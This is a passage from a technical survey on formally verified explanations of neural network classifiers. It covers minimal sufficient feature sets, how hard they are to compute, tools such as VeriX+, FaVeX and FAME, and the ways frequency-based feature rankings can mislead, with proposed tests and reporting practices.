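We can work out the exact minimal explanation sets from the rule. Most inputs in class 1 have only one, either {1,2,3} or {1,4,5}. If x2 to x5 are all 1, the class is 1 whatever x1 is, so {2,3,4,5} is also a minimal set. Such inputs should make up about a quarter of class 1, which suggests that they are the 122 inputs with unusual groups at a threshold of 0.8, and that those groups are fragments of {2,3,4,5}. x2 and x4 appear together in this set, but neither needs the other to affect the class, because x2 matters only if x1 is 0 and x4 only if x1 is 1. The pair therefore fails VanderWeele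 and Richardson's test.

Vouk and colleagues also tested their method on ten artificial datasets with known rules, this time with SHAP and boosted trees. In eight of them, no group contained an irrelevant feature. The method also reported groups in a dataset with no interactions, where each feature predicted the class independently, because strong features end up in the same group even when they don't interact. They warn that correlation can also put features in the same group, and treat co-occurrence as a guide to which combinations to try.

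Another of the datasets has the rule "x1 > 0.5 or x2 > 0.7 or x3 < 0.4". Vouk and colleagues explain the rarer class, which here is class 0, and an input belongs to it only if all three conditions fail. The "or" in the rule therefore becomes an "and" for class 0, which is why the method found {1,3} and {1,2,3} even though each condition is sufficient alone for class 1.

### Testing co-occurrence against known interactions

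There seems to be no published test of whether co-occurrence in a neural network's minimal explanation sets recovers known interactions planted in its training data. The closest theoretical result concerns random forests, which combine many decision trees. In *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021) measure how often features appear together on paths through the trees, giving more weight to some depths than others. They prove that with enough data this measure reaches its maximum exactly for the planted groups of interacting features and unions of them, and give an algorithm that recovers the individual groups.

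The proof assumes that the features are independent and that the planted groups don't overlap. The loan rule would violate the second assumption, because x1 belongs to both {1,2} and {1,3}. Behr and colleagues explain that when groups overlap, there may be more than one right answer. For example, a function that is 1 when two features are both low or both high can also be written as 1 minus a function that is 1 when one is low and the other high. The groups are "low, low" and "high, high" in the first description and "low, high" and "high, low" in the second. Both descriptions give the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

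A test for networks could use 12 yes-or-no features, which give only 4,096 possible inputs. A table could hold the network's class for every input, so a program could find all the minimal explanation sets exactly without a solver. The planted rules should include an "and" with an "or" inside it, an "exclusive or", a rule like Vouk and colleagues' in which one feature selects the others, and a plain vote such as "at least three of five". The remaining features would be irrelevant, but some would be correlated with relevant ones in the training data.

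The test would need correct answers for both joint need and statistical interaction. Joint need can be checked in the table with VanderWeele and Richardson's condition. The planted formula shows which features interact statistically. The plain vote provides a check for false positives, because its features co-occur although its score is a sum and so has no interactions. The test should then compare lift and the share of sets containing both features with Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index, separately for each class. Shuffling the features among the sets, while keeping the size of each set and the number of sets per feature, would show how much co-occurrence arises by chance.

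If a network reproduces the planted rule on all 4,096 inputs, the rule determines its sets, and training adds nothing to the test. Networks trained on small or noisy samples would be more informative because they get some inputs wrong. If co-occurrence doesn't reveal a planted interaction in one of these networks, the table can be used to check whether the network learned it.

Larger groups would need a different search, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. *Iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) uses random intersection trees to find groups in random forests without listing them all. The method picks a random input of the chosen class and repeatedly intersects its feature set with those of other random inputs from that class. Groups that remain after many intersections are common in the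 class. To use this method with minimal explanation sets, one would first have to pick a set at random for each input. A feature that can be replaced by another would then tend to drop out of the intersections, even if every prediction needs one of the two.

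## How large a network can be explained this way?

The answer depends on whether we want a sufficient set or an exact frequency score. Researchers have found sufficient sets for image networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, although they could not show that these sets were minimal. An exact frequency score requires every minimal explanation set, and the group study described earlier listed them all for networks with 20 ReLUs.

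### Four costs

Answering one verification query, finding one minimal explanation set, finding a smallest one, and finding them all are four different tasks. Complexity theory compares tasks by how fast the work grows with the problem's size in the worst case. A problem is in the class *NP* if we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. It is *NP-complete* if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

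The deletion algorithm needs only one verification query per feature to find a minimal set, but each query can be slow. For ReLU networks these queries are NP-complete, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) recall in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They are in NP because we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once.

Finding a smallest sufficient set and deciding whether a feature is relevant are problems one level higher, in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. We could check proposed solutions to problems in this class quickly if we could get NP questions answered instantly. Checking that a proposed set of at most k features is sufficient takes one verification query. Checking that a feature is relevant takes two, one to confirm that a proposed set is sufficient and one to confirm that it stops being sufficient without the feature. For ReLU networks in general, both problems are as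 hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ, so they would still be hard with a perfect verifier.

Deciding relevance is hard for networks because it is already hard for classifiers written as logical formulas, such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)". A network with one hidden layer can compute any formula of this form on yes-or-no features. It uses one ReLU per bracket, here max(0, a + b − 1) and max(0, c − d), and returns class 1 if the outputs add up to at least 0.5. A method that decided relevance quickly for all such networks would therefore also decide it quickly for the formulas.

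Counting the sets can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, a network can have one ReLU, max(0, 1 − xi − xj), for each of several chosen pairs of features, and predict class 1 if the outputs add up to less than 0.5. When every feature is 1, all the ReLUs output 0, so the class is 1. Changing the class requires changing both features in at least one pair, so the contrastive sets are exactly the chosen pairs.

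With the pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, the minimal explanation sets are {2,3}, {1,3} and {2,4}. Features 2 and 3 score 2/3, and features 1 and 4 score 1/3. We can find one of these sets without a solver, because 0 is always the worst value for a free feature. But we can build such a network for any list of pairs, and computing frequency scores from a list of contrastive pairs is intractable in general. Exact frequency scores are therefore intractable for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Finding a smallest set is also hard, because it means solving minimum vertex cover, an NP-complete problem.

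### What makes a network easier to check?

These results concern the worst case, and many networks are easier. If the sum that enters a ReLU cannot change sign within the permitted region, the ReLU either always passes the sum on or always returns 0, so the solver can treat it as linear. Only the other ReLUs require the solver to split the problem into cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* attributes the difficulty of verification mainly to the number of units that behave non-linearly.

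Network size is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can be explained this way unless we also know the permitted region. A smaller ε leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, and training for provable robustness has a similar effect. In one of Bassan and colleagues' tests on MNIST, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation set from 59 to 219 pixels and the time from 53 to 110 seconds.

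The number of features can matter more than the size of the network. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so we can put the network's class for each one in a table, as in the test with 12 features suggested earlier. Exact frequency scores then follow from the table:

1. For each input that receives a different class from v, mark the set of features in which it differs from v.
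2. Mark every larger set that contains a marked set. This takes about ten million steps if we add one feature at a time. The marked sets are now those that can change the class.
3. A set S is sufficient if the set of features outside S is unmarked. It is minimal if, in addition, moving any member of S outside produces a marked set.

This method works for a network of any size, as long as we can run it a million times. It stops working when features have many values, since 20 features with five values each give about 10^14 inputs. When features are real-valued, no table can list every input, so we need a verifier.

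### Bundles of features

An early way to explain larger networks was to reduce the number of features. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) divided each image into *bundles*, groups of neighbouring pixels that the algorithm fixes or frees together. Their networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and classified digits or items of clothing. However, the free pixels could take any value, not only values within a small ε of the original.

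They also estimated how far a set is from the smallest possible one. One process shrinks a set by deleting pixels, which gives an upper bound on the smallest size. A second process runs in parallel to find a lower bound. It first looks for single pixels that can change the class, since every explanation set must contain all of them. It then looks for pairs of pixels that can change the class together, since every set must contain at least one pixel from each pair. The lower bound is the number of single pixels plus the fewest pixels needed to include at least one from every pair. For the input (1,1,1,1) in the one-unit network, the single feature x1 and the pair {x2, x3} give a lower bound of 2, which is the true minimum.

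Queries about single pixels are fast because all other pixels stay fixed. Pairs are more of a problem because a 784-pixel image has 306,936 of them. After an hour per image, the sets had on average at most 1.61 times as many pixels as the lower bound for images of digits, and 1.19 times as many for images of clothing. Bassan and Katz chose the 100 images in each dataset about which the networks were least confident, so ordinary images might give different ratios.

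With bundles, every run finished within the hour, but some runs with single pixels did not. The sets were larger with bundles, and the ratio of their size in pixels to the lower bound rose by 352% for digits and 39% for clothing. The union of the bundles is still a sufficient set of pixels, but it is rarely minimal, because a whole bundle stays in the set if even one of its pixels is needed.

Bundles would also make it easier to list all the sets. By Sperner's theorem, an image with 16 bundles has at most 12,870 minimal explanation sets. But the scores depend on how we choose the bundles. If we bundle x2 and x3 in the one-unit network, the only minimal explanation set for (1,1,1,1) consists of x1 and the bundle. Both score 1, although x2 and x3 score only 1/2 separately, because either one is enough when combined with x1.

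### A smaller network that stands in for the original

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead of the input. They remove units that behave alike in the permitted region and replace each one with the range of values it can take, so the smaller network returns a range of scores for each class rather than a single score. If the lowest possible score of the original class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the original network's prediction also stays the same throughout the permitted region.

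The earlier example with two hidden units, max(0, u) and max(0, −u), shows how replacing units with their ranges loses information. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1 when u is free. If the network subtracts both from 2.6, the ranges give a result of at least 0.6, which guarantees class 1. If it subtracts them from 1.6, as before, the ranges give only a lower bound of −0.4, which does not guarantee class 1.

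When a check on the smaller network fails, the algorithm tests whether the counterexample also changes the class in the original network. If it does, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm restores some of the removed units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time until it reaches the full network. Since it takes the features in the same order as ordinary deletion, it should end with the same set.

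| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Seconds, original network | Seconds, with smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The MNIST network has 1,400 hidden units in seven layers, and a single layer of the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million weights. These networks are much larger than those in the VeriX+ tests, but the permitted changes are very small. For CIFAR-10, brightness can change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a quarter of the 0.0039 gap between neighbouring brightness levels in a digital photograph, so no other ordinary photograph falls within the permitted range. Even so, the explanation sets contained an average of 308 of the 1,024 pixels when the algorithm stopped after 1,000 seconds.

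Bassan and colleagues prove that the final set is minimal, but the proof assumes that the verifier can decide every query on the full network. Two of the three networks use smooth sigmoid units, so exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply to them. For those two, the sets are probably minimal only in the sense that the verifier's bounds can't show that any remaining feature could be removed.

A guarantee is worth some computing time because the faster tools in their comparison often returned sets that were not sufficient. Anchors, a popular tool that judges sufficiency from sampled inputs, took about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the images in MNIST, 17% in GTSRB and 3% in CIFAR-10. Another method, called sufficient input subsets, did worse, at 22%, 6% and 0%.

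### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm differ by only a few free features, yet a standard verifier starts each one from scratch. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, which avoids this in two ways:

- It keeps the cases into which the verifier split the last query and starts the next query from them.
- It remembers the input that came closest to changing the class. When the algorithm frees another feature, FaVeX first varies only that feature, starting from the remembered input.

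Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins with binary search, but it switches to testing features one by one the first time a single feature fails. By then most of the easy features are free, and testing the rest in groups would mostly waste queries.

On a traffic sign network with 100 ReLUs, these changes cut the average time from 477 to 30 seconds without making the sets any larger. Most of the speedup came from the search around the remembered input. On convolutional networks, keeping the old cases made almost no difference, probably because they have too many ReLUs for the same splits to be useful twice.

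The largest network tested, CNN-7, has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. At this size, the usual procedure could not confirm that any pixel had to be in the set. FaVeX therefore uses the definition described earlier, reporting undecided pixels separately and letting them vary in later queries.

| Network and dataset | ReLUs | Pixels in the set | With a counterexample | Undecided | Seconds |
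|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | about 25,000 | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | about 25,000 | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | about 230,000 | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

The CNN-7 figures are averages over only three images, and the CNN-3 figures are averages over ten. All these networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. For CNN-7, each set contains more than half of the image, so the set is a poor explanation by itself.

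As in the earlier nine-feature example, a counterexample in this table may work only because undecided pixels changed too. A counterexample therefore makes a pixel a good candidate for relevance but doesn't prove that it is relevant, and a frequency score would require that proof.

### Freeing many features at once

Two features may be safe to free separately but not together, like x2 and x3 for the input (1,1,1,1) in the one-unit network. *FAME* handles this by calculating how much each feature could contribute to a change of class and adding up the contributions of all the features to be freed.

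It gets these contributions from CROWN, the bound method mentioned earlier. For each rival class i, CROWN gives an upper limit on the rival's score minus the original class's score:

difference ≤ bi + (sum of cij over the free features j)

The number bi is the limit when no feature is free, and cij is the most that feature j can add to it. The class cannot change if the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival i, which means that the cij of the free features add up to at most −bi. The check on the one-unit network worked the same way, with 1.5 in place of −bi.

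With several rivals, finding the largest group of features that fits all the budgets is hard, so *FAME* uses a simpler rule. For each feature, it calculates the share of each rival's budget that freeing the feature would use, and takes the largest share. It repeatedly frees the feature for which this largest share is smallest. Suppose two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing the first feature would use 2 and 8, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule frees the third feature and then the first, which together use 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so it stays fixed. In the tests, this rule freed nearly as many features as an exact solver.

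The bounds are loose when every pixel can change. *FAME* therefore calculates them assuming that at most m pixels change at once, and frees at most m. It then recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and up to m others changing, and repeats this until it can't free any more.

The next table compares *FAME* with VeriX+ on four of the small networks that Wu and colleagues used. In the last two columns, VeriX+ starts from the set that *FAME* found and removes any remaining unnecessary pixels.

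| Network | VeriX+: pixels | Seconds | *FAME*: pixels | Seconds | Both: pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

*FAME* was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller sets on three of them. Its sets were close to minimal on these small networks, since VeriX+ could remove at most about nine more pixels on average. But the comparison depends on the set-up. For the first network, Wu and colleagues reported VeriX+ sets of 180 pixels, compared with 280 here.

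*FAME* also produced sets for a *ResNet*, a network in which some connections skip layers. This one has two blocks with such connections and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The test allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255. VeriX+ with an exact solver ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of *FAME* freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the first bounds were loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

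It is unclear how large the final sets were. The full method adds a last step that frees single pixels, and the paper reports that it freed 241 pixels on average. This is lower than the average without that step, even though the step can only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different images. By either average, more than half of the pixels stayed fixed, and without an exact solver nobody can tell how many of them needed to be.

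### Networks without interactions

Neural additive models avoid much of this difficulty. They pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results, so the worst value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. For a small ReLU network with a single input, the lowest output is easy to find because it lies at an end of the permitted range or at a kink in the curve. We can then add up how much each free feature could lower the score, as we did for the one-unit network.

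With two classes, this also gives a smallest explanation set directly. We free as many features as possible by starting with the one with the smallest drop and continuing in order until the next would push the total drop past the margin.

The number of minimal sets can still be enormous, but we can often count them without listing them. We round the drops to whole units, such as thousandths of the score, and order the features from the largest drop to the smallest. A sufficient set is minimal if removing its last member makes it insufficient, because every other member's drop is at least as large. So for each feature, we count the insufficient sets of earlier features that become sufficient when we add it.

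Whether a combination is sufficient depends only on the total of its drops, so the program can keep a table of how many combinations give each total instead of listing every combination. In the earlier example, where any 10 of 20 features guarantee the class, a table with a few hundred entries is enough to count all 184,756 sets. Counting again with one feature always included gives that feature's frequency score. Rounding can make the program misjudge sets very close to the threshold, and each additional class adds another total to track.

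This works only if the model has no interactions between features. As we saw, the smallest sets and frequency scores are already intractable to compute in general for the network built from pairs of features, a sum of small parts that each depend on two features. But a model without interactions cannot represent some simple rules, such as "exclusive or". In a sum of separate terms, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as those for (0,1) and (1,0), so no single threshold can separate the first pair from the second.

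### Language models

Tests on language have mostly used small classifiers. Bassan and colleagues applied their method to safeNLP, a benchmark of medical safety questions. Finding a set took 0.66 seconds, only slightly less than the 0.71 seconds on the original network, because the network has few non-linear units to remove. The features appear to be about 30 numbers that represent the whole sentence, so a reader cannot tell which words mattered from the sets, which average 6.7 features.

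Wu and colleagues' test on film reviews used a transformer and returned words, but it had only two classes. A model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Treating each token as a class could require 49,999 comparisons per query instead of one, just to explain a single token. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, language will probably require substantial changes to both verifiers and explanation methods, because words are discrete, and architectures other than ReLU networks will probably need better verifiers.

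### From one set to all of them

All the methods tested on larger networks return a single set per input. The table compares them with the group study, which listed every set.

| Result for one input | Network | Features | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minimal explanation set (group study) | 20 ReLUs | 10 | 183 seconds |
| One set, minimal if no query timed out (FaVeX) | 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 784 | 48 seconds |
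| One sufficient set (*FAME*) | ResNet with two blocks, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| One sufficient set (FaVeX) | 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1.8 hours |

The largest network for which one set has been certified has over 10,000 times as many ReLUs as the networks for which every set has been listed. Running the one-set methods repeatedly would be too slow to produce complete lists for the larger networks. At 4,447 seconds per set, finding 1,000 sets for one MNIST image on CNN-7 would take 51 days, and an image can have far more sets than that.

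Undecided queries are an even greater obstacle than time. The enumeration algorithm depends on the verifier to determine whether freeing each candidate group can change the class. If the verifier cannot decide, the algorithm cannot add the group to either list. It could skip the group and continue, but then the proof that it finds every explanation set would no longer hold. A few undecided queries could therefore cause it to miss any number of sets.

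Bounds like those in *FAME* could give an approximation that takes less computation. They treat the network as a sum of separate contributions, so with two classes we could count the sets that fit the budget as we would for an additive model. The result would describe the bounds rather than the network, and would be useful only where the bounds are tight. On the ResNet, where the first round could free only five or six pixels, it would be of little use.

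Even on large networks, features with a score of exactly 1 are much easier to identify, because this takes only the single-feature queries that Bassan and Katz found to be fast. But on a network trained for robustness, few pixels are likely to change the class by themselves, so most of the ranking would remain unknown.

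## When does a frequency ranking mislead, and how can it be tested?

A frequency ranking can mislead even when the solver has found every minimal explanation set. The score can depend on how many columns of a table store the same fact, and it ignores how confident the network is. If the sets contain nearly every feature, or none, the scores barely differ between features. Even a good ranking describes only one trained network, which may have learned something that isn't true of the world.

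### Duplicated features

Suppose a network returns class 1 exactly when a and b are both on, or when c and at least one of d1 to dk are on. If every feature is on, the minimal explanation sets are {a,b} and {c,d1} to {c,dk}, so c scores k/(k+1) and a scores 1/(k+1). The two features tie at 0.5 when k = 1, but c scores 0.9 and a scores 0.1 when k = 9.

If d1 to d9 are nine different qualifications, a higher score for c seems fair, because c can combine with any of them. If they are nine copies of the same yes-or-no answer, c leads only because someone stored that answer nine times.

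If the nine copied columns always agree in the training data, the data do not determine what a trained network does when the columns differ. The four networks below make identical predictions whenever the columns agree, so no test on such data can distinguish them. Yet their scores for the input with every feature on differ greatly.

| What c needs for class 1 | Minimal explanation sets | Score of c | Score of a |
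|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| any of the nine columns | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| at least five of the nine | 127 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| all nine | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weighting the sets by size barely helps. In the second row, every set has two features, so c still scores nine times as much as a. In the third row, the ratio falls from 126 to 42.

The best remedy is to merge the nine identical columns into one feature, d, before counting, so that the solver always fixes or frees them together. Every row then has the sets {a,b} and {c,d}, and all four features score 0.5.

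Features that are only correlated are harder to handle, because the analyst has to decide how strong a correlation justifies merging them. Merging too much hides real differences, as it did when we bundled x2 and x3 in the one-unit network. A sensible precaution is to count with and without merging, and to rely only on the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

If one feature strictly implies another, the coverage comparison that Cooper and Amgoud propose can replace merging. In one of their examples, a classifier returns class 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. A pregnant woman has two minimal explanation sets, {woman} and {pregnant}, so each feature scores 0.5. Since every pregnant person in the example is a woman, {woman} has wider coverage. The comparison keeps only that set, and its feature then scores 1. For the nine identical columns, the comparison would keep one of the sets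 {c,d1} to {c,d9}, which restores the tie between a and c. But the choice of column is arbitrary, so one copy would score 0.5 and the other eight would score 0.

### The class can be safe while the confidence falls

A minimal explanation set guarantees the class, but not the network's confidence in it. For the input (1,1,1,1), the one-unit network has a score of 2, and the threshold is 0.5. With only x1 and x2 fixed, the score can fall to 1. If we require the score to stay at 1.5 or above, the only minimal set is {1,2,3}, and the frequencies of x2 and x3 rise from 0.5 to 1, the same as x1's.

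*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) defines a set's *minimum confidence threshold* as the model's lowest confidence on any input that matches the set. Its algorithm works like the deletion algorithm but frees a feature only if this minimum stays above a chosen level. The resulting set is still minimal because this stricter condition is also monotone.

The tests used boosted trees, not neural networks, with 100 inputs from each class of four datasets. The table shows averages for the positive class, where a confidence of 0.5 is the boundary between the classes. The stricter sets had to preserve at least 75% of the input's score, measured before the model converts it to a confidence.

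| Dataset (features) | Model's confidence | Guaranteed by ordinary set | Size | Guaranteed by stricter set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

On Spambase, the model was 92% confident on average, but the ordinary sets guaranteed only 52% confidence. This is partly because the deletion algorithm keeps freeing features as long as the predicted class stays the same, so it tends to end close to the decision boundary.

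Requiring a higher guaranteed confidence can also change which features appear. For one person in the Adult data, the ordinary set guaranteed a confidence of 0.51 and included age and occupation. A set that guaranteed 0.89 had marital status, working hours and capital losses in their place. The two sets shared three other features.

Chagas and colleagues also searched for sets of the same size with a higher minimum confidence, and found one for 1% to 34% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and class. Sets of equal size can therefore guarantee different levels of confidence, and neither the basic nor the weighted frequency score reflects this.

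A natural test is to compute the frequency scores at several confidence levels. For a neural network, this changes only the verification query. The solver searches for an input where the original class leads by less than a chosen margin, rather than one where the class changes. A feature that ranks high at every level is a safer finding than one that ranks high only at the decision boundary. However, requiring a larger margin makes the explanation sets larger.

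### Very large sets and empty sets

The average feature score for an input is the average size of its sets divided by the number of features. In the negative class of MAGIC, the ordinary sets contained an average of 6.5 of the ten features, and the stricter ones 8.4. If these sets are typical, the average score rises from 0.65 to 0.84, which leaves less room for scores to differ between features.

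In the extreme case, all the features tie. If a network with 20 yes-or-no features needs at least 19 of them to be on, the input with every feature on has 20 minimal explanation sets, and each feature scores 0.95. The scores are correct, but we learn little more from them than that the network needs nearly all the features.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) notes that explanations of this kind can become too large to understand when there are many variables, and uses known constraints between features to shorten them. Contrastive sets are another option, because they tend to be small when explanation sets are large. For example, if the only explanation set contains all 20 features, each feature is a contrastive set by itself, and "changing any one feature can change the class" is easier to understand than a list of 20 features.

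The opposite problem arises when no permitted change can alter the class. The empty set is then the only minimal explanation set, so every feature scores 0, even those the network uses. In the one-unit network, all the scores were 0 when each feature could change by at most 0.3, although three of the four features affect its output.

Empty sets can distort averages over many inputs. Suppose a feature scores 0.5 on every input with a non-empty set. If 10% of the inputs in one class and 60% in another have the empty set, the feature's average is 0.45 in the first class and 0.2 in the second. The feature seems to matter more for the first class, but the classes differ only in how many predictions no permitted change can alter. Reporting the share of empty sets separately from the average over the remaining inputs avoids this confusion.

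Carter and colleagues' method for finding sufficient input subsets has a related problem. It returns no subset for a class that the model already assigns to an input made entirely of average feature values. They regard such a class as a default decision, for which it is hard to say what in the input is responsible. If every feature in the loan example averages 0.5, the average applicant scores 0 and is rejected (class 0), so the method would explain approvals but never rejections.

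### A fact about the network, not the world

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed that image classifiers can make confident predictions from a few pixels that mean nothing to people. They searched CIFAR-10 photographs for sufficient input subsets that kept the network at least 99% confident. Three types of convolutional network needed only 22 to 26 of each image's 1,024 pixels on average.

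The ResNet18 network was 94.8% accurate when given only the best 5% of the pixels in each image, compared with 95.2% on full images. With a random 5%, it was 10% accurate, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Four people classified 100 of the masked images. They got 19% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40% when shown 30%, and 68% when shown half. People get roughly 94% right on full images.

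On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the Inception v3 network needed 9% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident. These pixels were often near the edges of the image. For a photograph of a pizza, they showed the shape of the plate and the table behind it.

These groups of pixels are not minimal explanation sets, because the method tests them only against a baseline value. A formal guarantee requires many more pixels. In the VeriX+ tests on CIFAR-10, it required about half of the image.

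Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the 5% images, and these were about as accurate as networks trained on full images. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns in the data, but the way the pixels were selected may explain at least part of this result. ResNet20, a smaller network, was 92.5% accurate on full images but 94.9% accurate when trained and tested on pixels that ResNet18 had selected. Since 5% of an image can't contain more information than the whole, the extra accuracy probably comes from the selection. ResNet18 kept the pixels that supported its own prediction, so their positions could reveal that prediction to the new network.

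The most important result for frequency rankings comes from Carter and colleagues, who used one ResNet18 to reduce images to 5% of their pixels. They then gave these images to a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start. The first network was 94.8% accurate on them, and the second was 25.8% accurate. Both networks classified full images well, but the pixels that were enough for the first were usually not enough for the second. Counting how often pixels appear in such sets therefore describes one network, not what makes something a ship or a bird.

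A high count is not evidence that a feature causes the outcome in the real world either. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors had placed in the photographs when they already suspected cancer. If the ruler is in every minimal explanation set, its score of 1 is a correct and useful warning that the network depends on it.

Explanation sets can agree with real mechanisms, but showing this requires evidence from outside the network. In a 2019 paper, Carter and colleagues tested networks that predict whether a protein binds to a piece of DNA. Across 422 datasets, their sets resembled known binding patterns more closely than the sets from other explanation methods did. Biologists had established these patterns independently, so the comparison could show that the networks had learned something real.

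Later work has found similar behaviour in language models. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues masked 80% of the input to BERT, an early language model, and it kept more than 90% of its performance on tasks that included finding code that matches a description and detecting duplicate bug reports. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) argues that networks that base their predictions on more evidence are more accurate. If so, the number of sets is worth reporting alongside the frequency score, which doesn't show that number because it is divided by it.

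*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that models answering questions about images can give the same answers when much of the image is missing. On 149 questions whose correct answer was yes, removing the image brought the average support for "yes" close to the decision boundary. Analyzing only the answers would miss most of this drop, just as the frequency score misses a loss of confidence that doesn't change the predicted class.

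The counts depend only on which class each input receives, so they also don't show how the network computes its answer. A network with two hidden units, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x1 + x3 − 1), returns class 1 if the units' sum is at least 0.5. On features of 0 or 1, it follows the same loan rule as the one-unit network, so all its frequency scores are the same. But it has separate units for "employed and male" and "employed and an owner", while the one-unit network adds up the features. Telling the two networks apart requires looking at their units.

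### Tests of a ranking

**Planted rules.** A researcher can train a network on data with a known rule and add a misleading marker, like the ruler, that usually agrees with the class in the training data but isn't part of the rule. The researcher can then test whether the network uses the marker by scrambling it in new data, which doesn't require computing any sets. If accuracy falls from 98% to 60% but the marker's average score is close to 0, something is wrong with the count or the choice of inputs. It is less worrying if the marker has a positive score but accuracy barely changes, which can happen because the sets also cover combinations that rarely occur. The rule with d1 to d9 is a good second test because it is small enough to get exact scores from a table of all inputs, and the researcher can see what happens when the nine columns are copies in the training data.

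One way to test a frequency ranking is to train ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Ranking the features for each network on the same inputs shows how much the ranking depends on chance in training. If the networks are equally accurate but their rankings differ, each ranking describes only its own network. A ranking that stays the same is better evidence about what this kind of training produces, though all ten networks could have learned the same flaw in the data.

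Because the scores depend on ε, which sets the size of the permitted region, the researcher should repeat the count with other values, for example half and twice the original. Choosing a region because its ranking looks most plausible would defeat the purpose of the test.

To compare two features, we can subtract their scores for each input and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. Suppose feature A averages 0.42 and feature B averages 0.38 over 400 randomly chosen inputs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√400 = 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. It includes 0, so we can't tell from these inputs which feature ranks higher. The interval accounts only for the random choice of inputs, not for the effects of the seed, the permitted region or an incomplete search.

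One test is to run the search again with the order in which the algorithm tries the features reversed. If the list of sets is complete, this cannot change the scores, so any difference means there was a mistake or the search stopped early. If the list is partial, the difference gives a rough idea of the bias.

The pixel experiments show how large this effect can be. Carter and colleagues mapped how often each pixel position was in the 5% kept for ResNet20, and these pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge. When they broke ties between pixels at random on a sample of 1,000 images, the concentration moved towards the centre. The network had not changed, so the original tie-breaking method had caused the concentration at the bottom edge. For ResNet18, a different search method produced a map with many more pixels near the edges. Neither map shows how often a pixel appears among all the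 subsets the network would accept. Carter and colleagues reply that both maps are accurate because the network accepts every subset in them, but this only shows that the individual subsets are valid.

### What to report with the counts

Other people can interpret a frequency ranking only if its authors state:

- the type of network, its accuracy and the number of seeds;
- what counts as a feature, and which columns or pixels they merged;
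- the permitted region, including ε, any constraints and the required confidence;
- how they chose the inputs, and how many there were in each class;
- whether a solver proved that each set is sufficient, or a program only tested it on masked or sampled inputs;
- whether they found every set, and if not, the search order, the stopping rule and the number of undecided queries;
- whether the score is basic or weighted, and whether they pooled the sets or averaged the scores;
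- the number and size of the sets, the share of inputs with the empty set, and the share they gave up on.

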